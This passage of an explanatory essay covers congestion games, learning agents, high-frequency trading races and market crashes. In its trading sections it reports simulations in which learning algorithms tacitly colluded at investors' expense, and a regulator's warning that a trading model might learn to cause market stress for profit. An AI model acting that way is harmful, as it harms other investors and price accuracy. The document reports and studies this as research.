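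The price of anarchy measures only the worst equilibrium, and altruism improves the best one. The optimum is an equilibrium for complete altruists, because no change can lower the total. For partial altruists, Chen and colleagues prove that the total at the best equilibrium is at most 2/(1 + α) times the optimal total. Altruists who start near a good outcome, or who can coordinate a joint move, may therefore do much better than in the worst case.

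Altruism also improves the worst case when each agent picks just one resource from the same list, such as one of several servers. With straight-line costs, the limit is 4/(3 + α). If instead a share α of the agents are complete altruists and the rest are selfish, Chen and colleagues prove a limit of (4 − 2α)/(3 − α). Both limits fall from 4/3 to 1 as α rises from 0 to 1.

*On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (2013) reports that with very many tiny agents, the price of anarchy falls as all of them become more altruistic. In that case, altruism works like a partial toll. On Pigou's roads, if drivers count half the delay they cause others, traffic is the same as with two equal fleets, and the average trip takes 46.7 seconds.

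Adding altruistic drivers to selfish traffic can make congestion worse. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) considers series-parallel networks shared by selfish commuters and complete altruists, such as benevolent self-driving cars. In the worst case, adding altruists can raise total travel time by a larger factor than the price of anarchy of all-selfish traffic. This worst-case harm is greatest when exactly half the traffic is altruistic, and it disappears as the share approaches none or all. Altruists can cause harm because each picks the route that would add least to total travel time if everyone else stayed put, but the selfish drivers change their routes in response. *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Hill and Brown, 2024) gives conditions under which altruists are nevertheless certain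 to reduce congestion on such networks.

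## 2006 to 2026: agents that learn instead of calculating

Tolls, central guidance and altruism change what agents do at equilibrium, but the results about them assume that agents reach that equilibrium. Most drivers and programs don't know enough about the others to calculate it, so they try a route, see how long it takes and adjust. Whether the results still apply depends on how the agents adjust and how fast.

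### Regret

Regret is how much worse an agent did over time than it would have done by always making the one choice that turned out best in hindsight. Suppose a driver's trips took 300 minutes in total over ten days. Taking the main road every day would have taken 270 minutes, and taking the bypass every day would have taken 280. The driver's regret is 30 minutes, or 3 minutes a day. An agent has vanishing regret if this daily average falls to zero or below in the long run, whatever the other agents do.

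A learning rule called multiplicative weights can achieve this. The agent keeps a probability for each route. After each round it multiplies each probability by (1 − ε)ᶜ, where c is that route's travel time in minutes and ε is a learning rate between 0 and 1. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If ε is 0.2 and one of two roads took a minute longer than the other, the odds of taking the slower road fall by 20 percent, so a 50 percent chance becomes 44 percent. The agent's regret vanishes if ε shrinks at a suitable pace over time. The rule requires the agent to find out how long the other routes took.

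Avrim Blum, Eyal Even-Dar and Katrina Ligett proved in 2006 that if there are very many drivers, each with a negligible effect on traffic, and all have vanishing regret, the average trip on most days takes little longer than the quickest route available. In 2008 Blum, MohammadTaghi Hajiaghayi, Ligett and Aaron Roth showed that in several kinds of game, the price of anarchy also limits the average cost of learners whose choices never settle.

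Roughgarden's smoothness argument of 2009 explains why. The proofs of 4/3 and 5/2 use equilibrium only once, to say that no agent would gain by switching to its choice at the social optimum. That choice is a fixed one, so agents with vanishing regret cannot gain by it on average either. Smoothness then applies to each round separately, and averaging over the rounds gives

average cost ≤ λ × optimum + μ × average cost + average regret,

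where the regret is the total for all agents. Therefore

average cost ≤ (λ × optimum + average regret)/(1 − μ).

Once the regret has vanished, this equals the earlier limit of λ/(1 − μ) times the optimum. The limit on harm from upgrades also holds, even if the drivers never reach an equilibrium. If travel times rise linearly with traffic and there are very many drivers, an upgrade that leaves the optimum no worse can raise the long-run average travel time by at most a third.

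Learners may also avoid the worst equilibria. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) proves that the equilibria behind the tightest limits in congestion games are unstable, so natural learning rules lead to them from almost no starting point. The earlier example of three firms that use one another's servers shows this instability. No firm gains if it is the only one to go back to its own servers, but once one does, another can cut its time from 6 minutes to 4 by following.

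### Two roads that never settle

These guarantees put few limits on what happens before regret has vanished. *The Route to Chaos in Routing Games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) studies that period for drivers who use multiplicative weights to choose between two roads. Suppose the first road takes Ax minutes when a share x of the drivers uses it, and the second takes B(1 − x). The two times are equal when x = b, where b = B/(A + B). This equilibrium is also the social optimum, so the price of anarchy is 1.

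All drivers start with the same probability x of taking the first road. Because there are so many of them, x is also the share who take it. The first road's trip is longer than the second's by

Ax − B(1 − x) = (A + B)(x − b),

so the learning rule multiplies the odds of the first road by (1 − ε) raised to this power. If x′ is the next day's share, then

x′/(1 − x′) = x/(1 − x) · exp(−a(x − b)), with a = (A + B)·ln(1/(1 − ε)).

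Solving for x′ gives

x′ = x/(x + (1 − x)·exp(a(x − b))).

The number *a* measures how strongly the drivers as a group respond to an imbalance. It grows with the learning rate. It also grows with demand, because more drivers make both roads slower.

If the share on the first road exceeds b by a small amount d, the next day it will differ from b by about (1 − a·b(1 − b))·d. When a·b(1 − b) is below 1, the imbalance shrinks and stays on the same side. When it is between 1 and 2, the drivers overshoot, but by less each day. When it is above 2, each overshoot is bigger than the last, and the equilibrium is unstable.

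Take 10,000 drivers and two identical roads, each of which takes a minute for every 1,000 drivers on it. Then A and B are both 10, b is 0.5, and the drivers can settle only if a is at most 8. With a learning rate of 0.26, a is 6. With a learning rate of 0.39, it is 10. If 60 percent of the drivers take the first road on the first day, the shares on that road are:

| Day | Slower learners (a = 6) | Faster learners (a = 10) |
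|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 45% | 36% |
| 3 | 52% | 70% |
| 4 | 49% | 24% |
| 5 | 51% | 81% |
| 6 | 50% | 16% |
| 7 | 50% | 85% |

The slower learners settle into an even split between the two routes, and each trip takes 5 minutes. With the faster learners, the share on each route ends up jumping between about 85.5 percent and 14.5 percent. On any given day, 8,550 of them take 8.55 minutes and the other 1,450 take 1.45, so the average trip takes 7.5 minutes, about 1.5 times the optimum.

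Only the learning rate differs between the two columns. Learning faster can be an upgrade in the sense used so far. As long as a·b(1 − b) is below 1, yesterday's slower road is still the slower one today, so a driver who reacts more strongly than everyone else gains. If all drivers react much more strongly, all of them can lose. They lose because they no longer reach the equilibrium, which is as good as before, so this is not a Braess-type paradox.

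More traffic has the same effect as faster learning. With 1,000 drivers on these two roads, the equilibrium becomes unstable at a learning rate of 0.98. With 10,000 drivers the threshold is 0.33, and with 100,000 it is 0.04. As traffic or the learning rate increases further, nearly all the drivers switch back and forth between the roads together, and the average travel time approaches twice the optimum.

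When the two roads differ, raising a eventually makes the swings chaotic. With b = 0.7, the swings first repeat every two days, then every four, and later never repeat. Yet Chotibut and colleagues prove that the long-run average share on each road is exactly the equilibrium share, so an analyst who looked only at long-run average traffic counts would think the drivers were at equilibrium. The swings do raise the average travel time, which is 1 + V/(b(1 − b)) times the optimum, where V is the average squared distance of x from b.

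### Why the regret guarantee does not prevent this

The drivers who jump back and forth average 7.5 minutes, while someone who always took the first road would need 8.55 minutes one day and 1.45 the next, or 5 on average. Their regret is therefore 2.5 minutes a day, and it never shrinks because the learning rate stays the same. With λ = 1 and μ = 1/4, this regret raises the theorem's upper limit on the average trip from 6.7 minutes to 10. The theorem still holds, but the limit is useless here because the average trip can't exceed 10 minutes even with everyone on one road.

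If the learning rate shrinks over time, the regret does vanish, but perhaps not soon. For k routes and a longest possible trip of M minutes, Chotibut and colleagues give a standard limit on the average regret after T days:

(M + 1)·√(ln k / T).

On the two example roads, M is 10 and k is 2. The limit falls below half a minute after 336 days, and below 6 seconds after about 23 years. Drivers may well do better than the limit. But M is the length of the worst possible jam, which in a real city is far longer than an ordinary trip. For New York, they suggest that the guarantee could take hundreds of years to become useful. If demand grows fast enough to offset the shrinking learning rate, a never falls below the threshold, although no city can grow forever.

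The loss can be much greater on roads where delays rise more steeply. Suppose the travel time on two identical roads grows with the pth power of traffic. If everyone crowds onto one road at a time, each trip takes 2ᵖ times as long as with an even split. With fourth powers, that is 16 times as long, compared with a limit of 2.15 times at equilibrium. Piliouras and colleagues prove that some standard learning rules can lead to exactly this loss. They add that the usual proofs of convergence rule it out by assuming that each learning step is scaled to the worst possible congestion, so agents barely respond to ordinary delays.

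Simulations by Anuja Meetoo Appavoo, Seth Gilbert and Kian-Lee Tan provide some evidence that this matters outside the theory. In the simulations, 20 devices chose among three wireless networks. Devices that used multiplicative weights failed to settle and did worse than devices that followed a simple greedy rule.

### Smaller steps, staggered updates and mixed learners

A small change to the learning rule can restore convergence. Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, compare the rule described above, which multiplies each probability by (1 − ε)ᶜ, with one that multiplies it by 1 − εc. Under the second rule, agents who start with a nonzero chance of making each choice converge to an equilibrium in every atomic congestion game, even if their learning rates differ, whereas under the first, even two agents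 on two roads can cycle or behave chaotically.

The second rule limits how fast agents can learn, because εc must stay below 1 for the probabilities to stay positive. On roads where a trip can take 10 minutes, ε must be less than 0.1. That is well below 0.33, where the first rule becomes unstable in the example with 10,000 drivers.

Staggering the updates also helps. Drivers who switch one at a time, and only when they gain, must eventually settle, because each switch lowers the potential. Partial staggering can be enough. If a random half of the drivers update each day, the traffic shifts only half as far, so near equilibrium a group with a = 10 behaves like one with a = 5 and settles.

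Mixing fast and slow learners is less reliable. For drivers who all start near an even split, stability depends on the average of their values of a. If 90 percent of them have a = 4 and the other 10 percent have a = 60, the few fast learners raise the average to 9.6, which is enough to make the equilibrium unstable. Letting agents adjust their own learning rates is not enough either. In *Chaos persists in large-scale multi-agent learning despite adaptive learning rates* (2023), agents do this according to a measure similar to regret, and large populations still become chaotic. When two routes seem about equally good, these agents learn faster in order to find a difference between them, which is the wrong response near an equilibrium because the routes there really are equally good.

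*Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Michou, Kontalexi and Fotakis, 2026) presents a rule that provably converges when all agents have the same options and every resource slows down with use. Each agent takes smaller and smaller steps and is penalized for differing from the average agent. It can estimate that average from the number of others on the resources it uses, so the agents don't have to communicate. The most any agent could expect to gain by deviating shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^(1/3) after t rounds. At that rate, reducing it tenfold takes a thousand times as many rounds.

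The drawback of the penalty is that it leads all agents to the same probabilities. Two agents with two identical servers would do best to take one each. Under this rule, each chooses at random, so they pick the same server half the time and the average cost is 50 percent higher. With 100 agents, the increase is only 1 percent.

People may damp the swings without any special rule, as the fully informed groups in Noussair and Qiao's experiment did with practice.

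### Learners who do better than the equilibrium

Failing to reach the equilibrium can help the group in Braess's network, unlike on two parallel roads, where the equilibrium is the optimum. In *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning*, Carissimo, Nagler and Nax (2025) simulated 100 agents in Braess's network for 100,000 rounds. A trip takes 1.5 units of time if the agents split evenly between the two old routes and 2 units at the equilibrium, where everyone uses the shortcut.

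The agents use Q-learning, a basic form of learning by trial and error. Each agent keeps an estimate of how long each route takes. It normally picks the route with the lowest estimate, but 1 percent of the time it picks at random. After each trip, it moves its estimate for that route toward the time the trip took, closing a fraction of the gap called the learning rate.

Travel times cycle instead of settling at 2. They drop suddenly toward 1.5, then rise slowly as agents return to the shortcut. This happens because an agent that leaves the shortcut when it is crowded keeps its high estimate of the travel time there after the crowd has gone, and corrects it only when it happens to try the shortcut again. The average trip is shorter than at equilibrium, and it is shortest when all agents learn fast, at rates between about 0.6 and 0.8. Economists call a similar pattern among sellers tacit collusion,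 because all the sellers do better than at equilibrium without any agreement.

These agents do well as a group because they have regret. If the others split evenly between the old routes, a lone agent on the shortcut needs 1 unit of time while everyone else needs 1.5. Learners with vanishing regret would discover this, and all of them would end up needing 2. Vanishing regret protects drivers from endless swings between two parallel roads, but here it removes the group's gain.

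The gain is also fragile, because Carissimo and colleagues found no common learning rate that every designer would want to keep. If all agents have a learning rate of 0.6, a designer can shorten one agent's trips by lowering that agent's rate to about 0.01, because a slow learner averages out the noise that the fast ones create. If all the others are slow, a fast learner has the advantage.

Better information has a similar effect. If agents can also learn how long the other routes took, each of them always does better by using that information. But when all of them use it, their estimates stay up to date, the cycles fade and travel times rise toward 2. As in a Braess-type paradox, an upgrade that benefits each agent individually makes the group worse off, although the equilibrium has not changed.

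The network in these simulations makes cooperation unusually easy. When everyone is on the shortcut, both old routes also take 2 units, so an agent loses nothing by leaving. In the earlier example with 4,000 drivers, a driver who left the shortcut would lose 5 minutes, so agents there might be less willing to leave.

### Steering learners

A central system may be able to keep learning agents near the optimum. In *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan, 2025), such a system shows each agent a signal, such as a color, before every trip. The colors mean nothing to the agents at first, but each agent keeps a separate set of estimates for every color. If an agent has learned to take the shortcut when it sees red and an old route when it sees blue, the system shows it blue to keep it off the shortcut. The system also considers how each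 signal will affect the agent's next update, so that estimates favoring the old routes last longer.

With 93 different signals, groups of 100 to 900 agents came very close to the optimum. With only three signals, they did about as well as with none, though they converged slightly faster. Random signals gave the worst results. The signals also have to vary, because an agent that always sees the same color uses only one set of estimates and learns as if there were no signal.

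The system in these simulations knows every agent's estimates, which no real navigation service could know. It also works by keeping agents mistaken about the shortcut, which would still be quicker for any one of them. The researchers warn that someone could use the same method to steer people toward other goals.

Designers who control all the agents can use a more direct method and change what the agents learn from. Tao, Baxter and Weaver (2001) tested this on Braess's original network in *A Multi-Agent, Policy-Gradient approach to Network Routing*. Their agents were routers, which forward packets of data and adjust their routing probabilities by trial and error. Each router learned from the total travel time of all packets instead of from its own results. The routers learned to leave the extra link empty, so a packet took 83 units of time, compared with 92 at equilibrium. Complete altruists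 like these can get stuck in bad arrangements on other networks, but here they found the optimum.

### When some learn faster than others

Total travel time can hide differences between agents. Michailidis and colleagues placed 100 Q-learners at each of two starting points and varied the two groups' learning rates, using a version of Braess's network where a new link raises the equilibrium travel time from 1.5 to 2. When both groups learned at the same rate, their trips took about equally long, and the total ended up between the optimum and the equilibrium. When one group learned up to five times as fast as the other, the slower learners had longer trips once the link opened, but the total was about the same as with equal learning rates.

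They also modeled the Amsterdam metro, where selfish choice is harmless at equilibrium. In the model, the North–South line, which opened in 2018, cuts the total cost at equilibrium by 24 percent and halves the gap between commuters from the west and the east. But if the eastern commuters learn faster, the western ones have longer trips than the equilibrium predicts. They may still be better off than without the line, because the predicted improvement is large. When another, hypothetical line was added, unequal learning rates sometimes kept the commuters from reaching the equilibrium at all.

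In the simulations of Braess's network with 100 agents, a lone slow learner did better than the fast learners around it, but here the slow learners do worse. This is probably because the slow learner in those simulations benefited from ignoring swings that would soon reverse, while the opening of a new line is a permanent change. The commuters who notice it first can take the best routes before the others adjust.

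## 2007 to 2026: faster and smarter trading systems

In the model of the Amsterdam metro, the commuters who adapted first took the best routes. Being first is worth far more in financial markets, where firms pay heavily to react a few thousandths of a second sooner. *Equilibrium High Frequency Trading* (Biais, Foucault and Moinas, 2012) gives the example of a $300 million cable under the Atlantic, built to cut a message's round trip between New York and London from 64.8 milliseconds to 59.6. Only a few trading firms would have access to it.

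### Racing for a stale price

A dealer on a stock exchange posts quotes, the prices at which it is ready to buy or sell. Suppose it bids £9.99 for 1,000 shares and offers to sell 1,000 at £10.01. The 2p gap, called the spread, pays the dealer for letting investors trade at once. Then a related price jumps, such as that of a stock-index future in Chicago, and every computer that tracks it can calculate that the share is now worth £10.05. The dealer sends a message to withdraw its offer, while rival firms send orders to buy at £10.01. The exchange handles these messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. No trade takes place if the dealer's message arrives first, but if a rival's order does, the rival gains £40 and the dealer loses £40.

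Traders call this latency arbitrage, where latency is the delay before a message takes effect. Nobody in the race has secret information. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) blame the design of exchanges. Even if ten firms see the news at the same instant and have identical equipment, the exchange has to process one firm's message first. If one of the ten is the dealer, it loses the race nine times out of ten, so it widens its spread to cover the losses, and ordinary investors pay more to trade.

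The race also gives firms a reason to buy speed that does them no good as a group. Suppose two firms compete for races worth £20 million a year in total. They win half each if they are equally fast, but a firm that alone has a new, faster link wins them all. The link costs £6 million a year. Their yearly profits, in millions of pounds and with Firm 1's first, are:

| | Firm 2 stays slow | Firm 2 buys the link |
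|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 stays slow | 10, 10 | 0, 14 |
| Firm 1 buys the link | 14, 0 | 4, 4 |

Buying the link adds £4 million to a firm's profit whatever the other firm does, so both buy it. Each then earns £4 million instead of the £10 million it earned before the link existed, which is a Braess-type paradox for the two firms. Dealers and investors are no worse off, because they lose £20 million a year in either case.

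The losers change if other firms can join the race. In Budish and colleagues' model, firms keep entering until their spending on speed uses up the whole prize. The racing firms then break even, and investors pay for all the equipment through wider spreads. The prize doesn't shrink as firms get faster. Budish and colleagues studied gaps between the prices of a future and a fund that both follow the S&P 500 index of US stocks. Between 2005 and 2011, the median duration of a profitable gap fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the typical profit per gap hardly changed.

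### When every institution is fast

Speed can also help traders find someone to trade with. Biais, Foucault and Moinas (2015), in *Equilibrium Fast Trading*, weigh that benefit against the harm fast traders do by acting on news before others see it. Their 2011 working paper gives formulas that can be used to build a small example.

Suppose an asset is equally likely to pay 10 more or 10 less than its average value. For its own reasons, such as taxes or a risk it wants to offset, each institution values the asset at 8 more or 8 less than it will pay. Fast institutions know in advance whether the asset will pay the higher or lower amount and always find a trading partner, while slow ones don't know and find a partner 90 percent of the time. The dealers on the other side can't tell fast orders from slow ones, and they set prices to break even.

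If all institutions are slow, their orders carry no information about the news, so they trade at the average value. Each gains 8 when it finds a partner, for an average of 7.2. If only one institution becomes fast, it gains 18 when the news agrees with its reasons for trading. When they conflict, it follows the news and gains 2, so its average is 10.

If all institutions are fast, dealers know that anyone who wants to buy has seen good news, so they charge the full 10 above the average value. An institution trades only when the news and its own reasons agree, which happens half the time. It gains 8 on each trade, so its average gain is 4. An institution that stayed slow would gain nothing, because it would pay 10 above average for an asset it expects to be worth only 8 above.

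| | All others slow | All others fast |
|---|---|---|
| This institution is slow | 7.2 | 0 |
| This institution is fast | 10 | 4 |

Everyone therefore becomes fast, and the average gain falls from 7.2 to 4 even if speed costs nothing. The institutions lose because some trades that would benefit both sides no longer take place, but prices become more accurate because every trade now reflects the news.

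The paradox depends on how easily slow institutions find trading partners. If they succeeded only 40 percent of the time, the average gain would rise from 3.2 to 4 when every institution became fast. Biais and colleagues prove that if slow institutions find a partner more than half the time, institutions as a whole do best with no fast trading. If they find one less than half the time, some fast trading can be worthwhile, but institutions often buy too much of it. In one example, slow institutions find a partner 30 percent of the time and every institution pays to be fast, although total gains would be highest if only 56 percent did.

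In another example, every institution buys speed if each expects the others to be fast, and none does if each expects the others to stay slow. Large institutions gain most from buying it because they can spread the fixed cost over more markets. Small ones may stay slow and eventually stop trading.

The 2015 article recommends a tax on investment in speed, similar to Pigou's remedy for crowded industries. Banning fast trading completely would be worse than letting traders choose between a market that admits fast traders and one that excludes them. The 2012 slides acknowledge that fast traders could enter the slow market undetected by trading through a broker, and that a tax in one country could drive them to another.

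### Counting races in London

These races were hard to measure because ordinary market data leave out failed orders, and so show the winner of a race but not the losers. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, used the London Stock Exchange's complete message records, which the UK's financial regulator had requested. The records contain about 2.2 billion messages on the 350 largest UK stocks over 43 trading days between August and October 2015. The researchers counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade on or withdraw the same quote at almost the same time, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed.

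The average stock among the 100 largest had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Most often, the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about 22 percent of trading volume in these stocks, and 44 percent under the researchers' broadest definition. The average race was worth only about £2, and one in five had lost money a second later. Six firms won 82 percent of all races.

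These small sums act like a tax of about half a basis point on trading, or 50p on a trade of £10,000. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that removing this tax would cut the cost of trading by 17 percent. They estimate that the sums total about £60 million a year in the UK and, by extrapolation, about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

The top six firms made about 80 percent of the trades at stale quotes, but they had posted only 42 percent of the quotes traded against. Money therefore flowed to them from other firms that post quotes, and from investors through wider spreads. Aquilina and colleagues say the cost matters to large investors but need not worry ordinary households saving for retirement.

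The study measures the prize but not what firms spend to compete for it. It is good evidence that racing harms other investors, but it doesn't show that the racing firms would be better off if they were all slower. The leading firms may well be making money, and Aquilina and colleagues note that these firms have a strong incentive to defend the present system.

It is harder to tell whether races are as common elsewhere. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) finds trades only microseconds apart in data from the Chicago futures exchange CME. Races are the leading explanation, but the public data leave out the failed attempts needed to confirm this.

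### Automation also made trading cheaper

A dealer with a faster computer can withdraw a stale quote before anyone trades on it, so automation can narrow spreads as well as widen them. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld tested this effect in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2008), using a change at the New York Stock Exchange. Until 2003, specialists on the floor updated the best quotes by hand. The exchange then automated the updates in stages, which encouraged computer trading in some stocks earlier than in others.

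After the change took effect for a large company's stock, its spread narrowed, and dealers lost less to traders with better information. Small stocks showed no significant effect, possibly because the test was too weak to detect one. Firms that supplied quotes kept part of the gain at first. Hendershott and colleagues suggest this was because few of them yet had algorithms good enough to compete for it. In the version published in 2011, they add that quotes came to reflect more news without trades having to move them.

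This result is consistent with the London study, because replacing a clerk with a computer can save investors far more than a race between computers costs them. Aquilina and colleagues accept that electronic trading has lowered costs overall and note that most of the decline came before the late 2000s. The 17 percent is a further saving that investors could have now, and it does not imply that they paid less in 1995.

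Speeding up the exchange itself can also help or harm. According to *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026), a model by Albert Menkveld and Marius Zoican shows that a faster exchange widens spreads only when news arrives frequently relative to ordinary investors' orders. *Data-driven measures of high-frequency trading* (2024) measures how much liquidity fast traders take from others' quotes and how much they supply, in order to separate the good and bad uses of speed. The paper predicts that fast traders will take more and supply less when quotes are stale.

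The evidence on price accuracy is also mixed. Jonathan Brogaard, Hendershott and Ryan Riordan found in 2014 that high-frequency traders tended to push prices toward their lasting level and away from temporary errors. But Brian Weller found in 2018 that US stock prices contained less information about upcoming company earnings where there was more algorithmic trading. These findings could both be right, because computers spread existing news quickly, but investors have less reason to dig up new information if algorithms detect their orders and trade ahead of them.

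### Auctions and speed bumps

Budish and colleagues propose to remove the prize by replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect all orders that arrive within, for example, a tenth of a second and execute them together at a single price. If the news in the earlier example breaks halfway through this interval, the dealer has 50 milliseconds to withdraw its offer, which is plenty. A rival that is 10 millionths of a second faster than the dealer benefits only if the news arrives in the last 10 millionths of a second of the interval, a 1 in 10,000 chance. Even then, if several rivals' orders arrive in time, they have to outbid one another, which pushes the price toward £10.05 and spares the dealer most of the loss.

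No major exchange had replaced continuous trading with such auctions when *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) reviewed the idea, though Turquoise, a London Stock Exchange platform, runs auctions at random times every few seconds. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes similar auctions at Cboe Europe and Deutsche Börse. These run alongside continuous trading, so firms can still race on the main market. Use of these auctions grew after the European Union limited trading in "dark pools", where orders are hidden, so the growth is only weak evidence that traders want protection from races. Newer venues such as OneChronos use more complex auctions, according to *Emergent Behaviour in Financial Markets* (2026).

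A speed bump delays messages instead of grouping them. The US exchange IEX holds every incoming order for 350 millionths of a second. This doesn't help a dealer withdraw a quote before a rival's order hits it, because both messages wait equally long. It does protect orders whose prices IEX updates itself, because those updates skip the delay. *Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* names another remedy for latency arbitrage, an asymmetric speed bump, which delays orders that would hit a quote but lets dealers withdraw quotes immediately.

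The fastest links between Chicago and New York use microwaves, which rain and snow disrupt, so bad weather temporarily removes fast traders' advantage. Andriy Shkilko and Konstantin Sokolov found in 2020 that trading costs fell during these disruptions. This supports the claim that the advantage harms other investors, although the disruptions were too short to show how firms would adapt to a permanent change.

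A speed bump on one exchange can also shift harm to others. When the Canadian exchange Alpha delayed most orders that would trade against a posted quote, Haoming Chen, Sean Foley and colleagues found that trading costs rose on competing exchanges, because dealers on Alpha could now use trades on those exchanges as a warning. A batch auction on a single exchange might have a similar effect, so a trial on one exchange may be a poor guide to a rule that covers all of them.

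### August 2007 and May 2010

Budish and colleagues also argued in a 2013 submission to the US futures regulator that batch auctions would make sudden crashes less likely. Two episodes show that automated traders can harm one another without any change in the equilibrium.

In the week of August 6, 2007, several hedge funds that chose stocks by computer suffered record losses. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo of MIT reconstructed the week by simulating a simple strategy of the kind such funds used. Each day it bought the stocks that had done worst the day before and sold borrowed shares of those that had done best. The strategy lost 6.85 percent between Tuesday and Thursday, then gained 5.92 percent on Friday.

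Khandani and Lo think the losses began when one or more large funds sold their positions in a hurry, perhaps to raise cash for losses elsewhere. Other funds held many of the same stocks, often with borrowed money. For example, a fund with $100 million of its own money and $700 million of borrowed money can hold $800 million of stocks. If the stocks fall by 1 percent, the fund has $792 million of stocks and only $92 million of its own money. To return to eight dollars of stocks for each dollar of its own, it must sell $56 million of stocks. If the funds' combined sales lower prices by less than 1 percent, the next round of selling is smaller and the decline dies out, but if they lower prices by more, each round is larger than the last.

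Competition had already reduced the funds' profits. The simulated strategy's average daily return fell from 1.38 percent in 1995 to 0.13 percent in 2007, and Khandani and Lo argue that funds borrowed more to make up for it. The gradual decline in returns is an equilibrium effect, since each new fund using the strategy leaves less profit for the rest. The losses of August 2007 were not an equilibrium effect, because the strategy was profitable again by Friday. Funds that had sold by then, and their clients, lost money to the buyers.

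The flash crash of May 6, 2010 took minutes instead of days. At 2:32 p.m. an investment firm's program began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. Its target was 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and then began trading them rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. The futures fell more than 5 percent in under five minutes. The exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover afterward.

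Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues studied records of every account that traded the contract that day. They concluded that high-frequency traders made the crash worse by selling ahead of slower traders, though the high-frequency traders did not start it or trade differently from usual. The losers were mainly investors who sold near the bottom. For a few minutes, prices also poorly reflected what companies were worth.

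In both episodes, a trader who bought while the others sold would have made a quick profit, so the low prices were not an equilibrium in the ordinary sense. The trading programs resembled the fast learners who kept overshooting on two identical roads. Each program's response made sense if the others did not change their behavior, but together the responses were too strong. The recovery after a five-second pause fits this explanation, because the pause gave traders time but no new options.

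An October 2011 version of the model by Biais and colleagues offers a different interpretation of the flash crash. When some traders are fast, the same market can have a good equilibrium and a bad one in which slow traders leave and each trade moves the price sharply. A crash could be a jump from the good equilibrium to the bad one. Speed would then be more directly to blame, because the bad equilibrium doesn't exist when all traders are slow. But the model has only one round of trading, so it can't explain why the market recovered within minutes.

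### Traders that learn to hold back

Learning algorithms can also harm other investors by trading too little. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market where a few algorithmic traders have private information about an asset's value and learn by trial and error how much to trade. The algorithms learned to earn more than theory predicts they would if they competed, although they had no agreement, means of communication or intention to cooperate.

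In a simplified version, two traders know that a share is worth £12 more than its price, and every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by £1. If they compete, each does best to buy 4,000 shares. The price rises by £8, leaving a gain of £4 a share, or £16,000 each. If each holds back and buys only 3,000, the price rises by £6 and each gains £18,000. The investors who sell to them lose £36,000 instead of £32,000. The price is also less accurate, ending £6 below the share's true value instead of £4.

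Each trader has a reason to cheat. If one buys 4,500 shares while the other buys 3,000, the first gains £20,250. Dou and colleagues found two ways the algorithms still held back. In one, random trading by others is light and investors who ignore information are common, so an algorithm can detect from the price that its rival has bought too much. It then trades aggressively for a while, which makes cheating unprofitable.

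In other conditions, the algorithms hold back because of a flaw in how they learn. An algorithm may place a large order just when random trades move the price against it. After the loss, it avoids large orders and so never gets the results that would correct its estimate. Large orders are more exposed to this bad luck than small ones, so all the algorithms come to favor small orders. The Q-learners on Braess's network beat the equilibrium in a similar way, by holding on to outdated estimates of the shortcut, but in that case every driver could gain. The trading algorithms gain at the expense of other investors and of price accuracy, so this is not a Braess-type paradox.

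Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement and that, by the paper's own account, there was none. His point about the word is fair, but the same people lose whatever the behavior is called. The lack of an agreement may even make the problem harder to solve, since antitrust law in most countries targets agreements. A stronger reason for caution is that the result comes from a simulated market with a few similar algorithms, while real traders face many rivals who use different methods.

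Language models have so far behaved differently in experiments. Thomas Henning and colleagues (2025) had them trade in a type of laboratory market where people often bid the price far above the asset's value before it crashes. The models mostly kept the price near the value. Trading in such a market only redistributes a fixed total of cash and dividends, so better models cannot make the traders poorer as a group. In a simulated stock market by Alejandro Lopez-Lira (2025), models told to act as dealers, bargain hunters or trend followers kept to those roles, and bubbles sometimes formed. Lopez-Lira warns that similar prompts could make many agents trade alike, which is how the funds of 2007 got into trouble.

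### What regulators know

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee also warned that firms using the same models could take similar positions and all sell in a crisis. It added that a trading model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators for the G20 countries, had warned in 2024 that shared models and data could make trading, lending and pricing more correlated, as Investment Executive reported.

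These are warnings about what could happen, not findings that AI has already caused a crash. In October 2025 the FSB told the G20 that regulators were still at an early stage in tracking AI's risks, according to Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025). The FSB found correlated trading, among other risks, especially hard to monitor because firms disclose too little about the models they use.

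In 2026 the FSB finalized 12 sound practices for financial firms that adopt AI. The consultation draft presented them as steps firms can consider, according to Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*. Wealth Professional's *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* reports that the board's main concerns that year were cyberattacks and the high prices of AI-related assets.

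## 2013 to 2026: what navigation apps did to traffic

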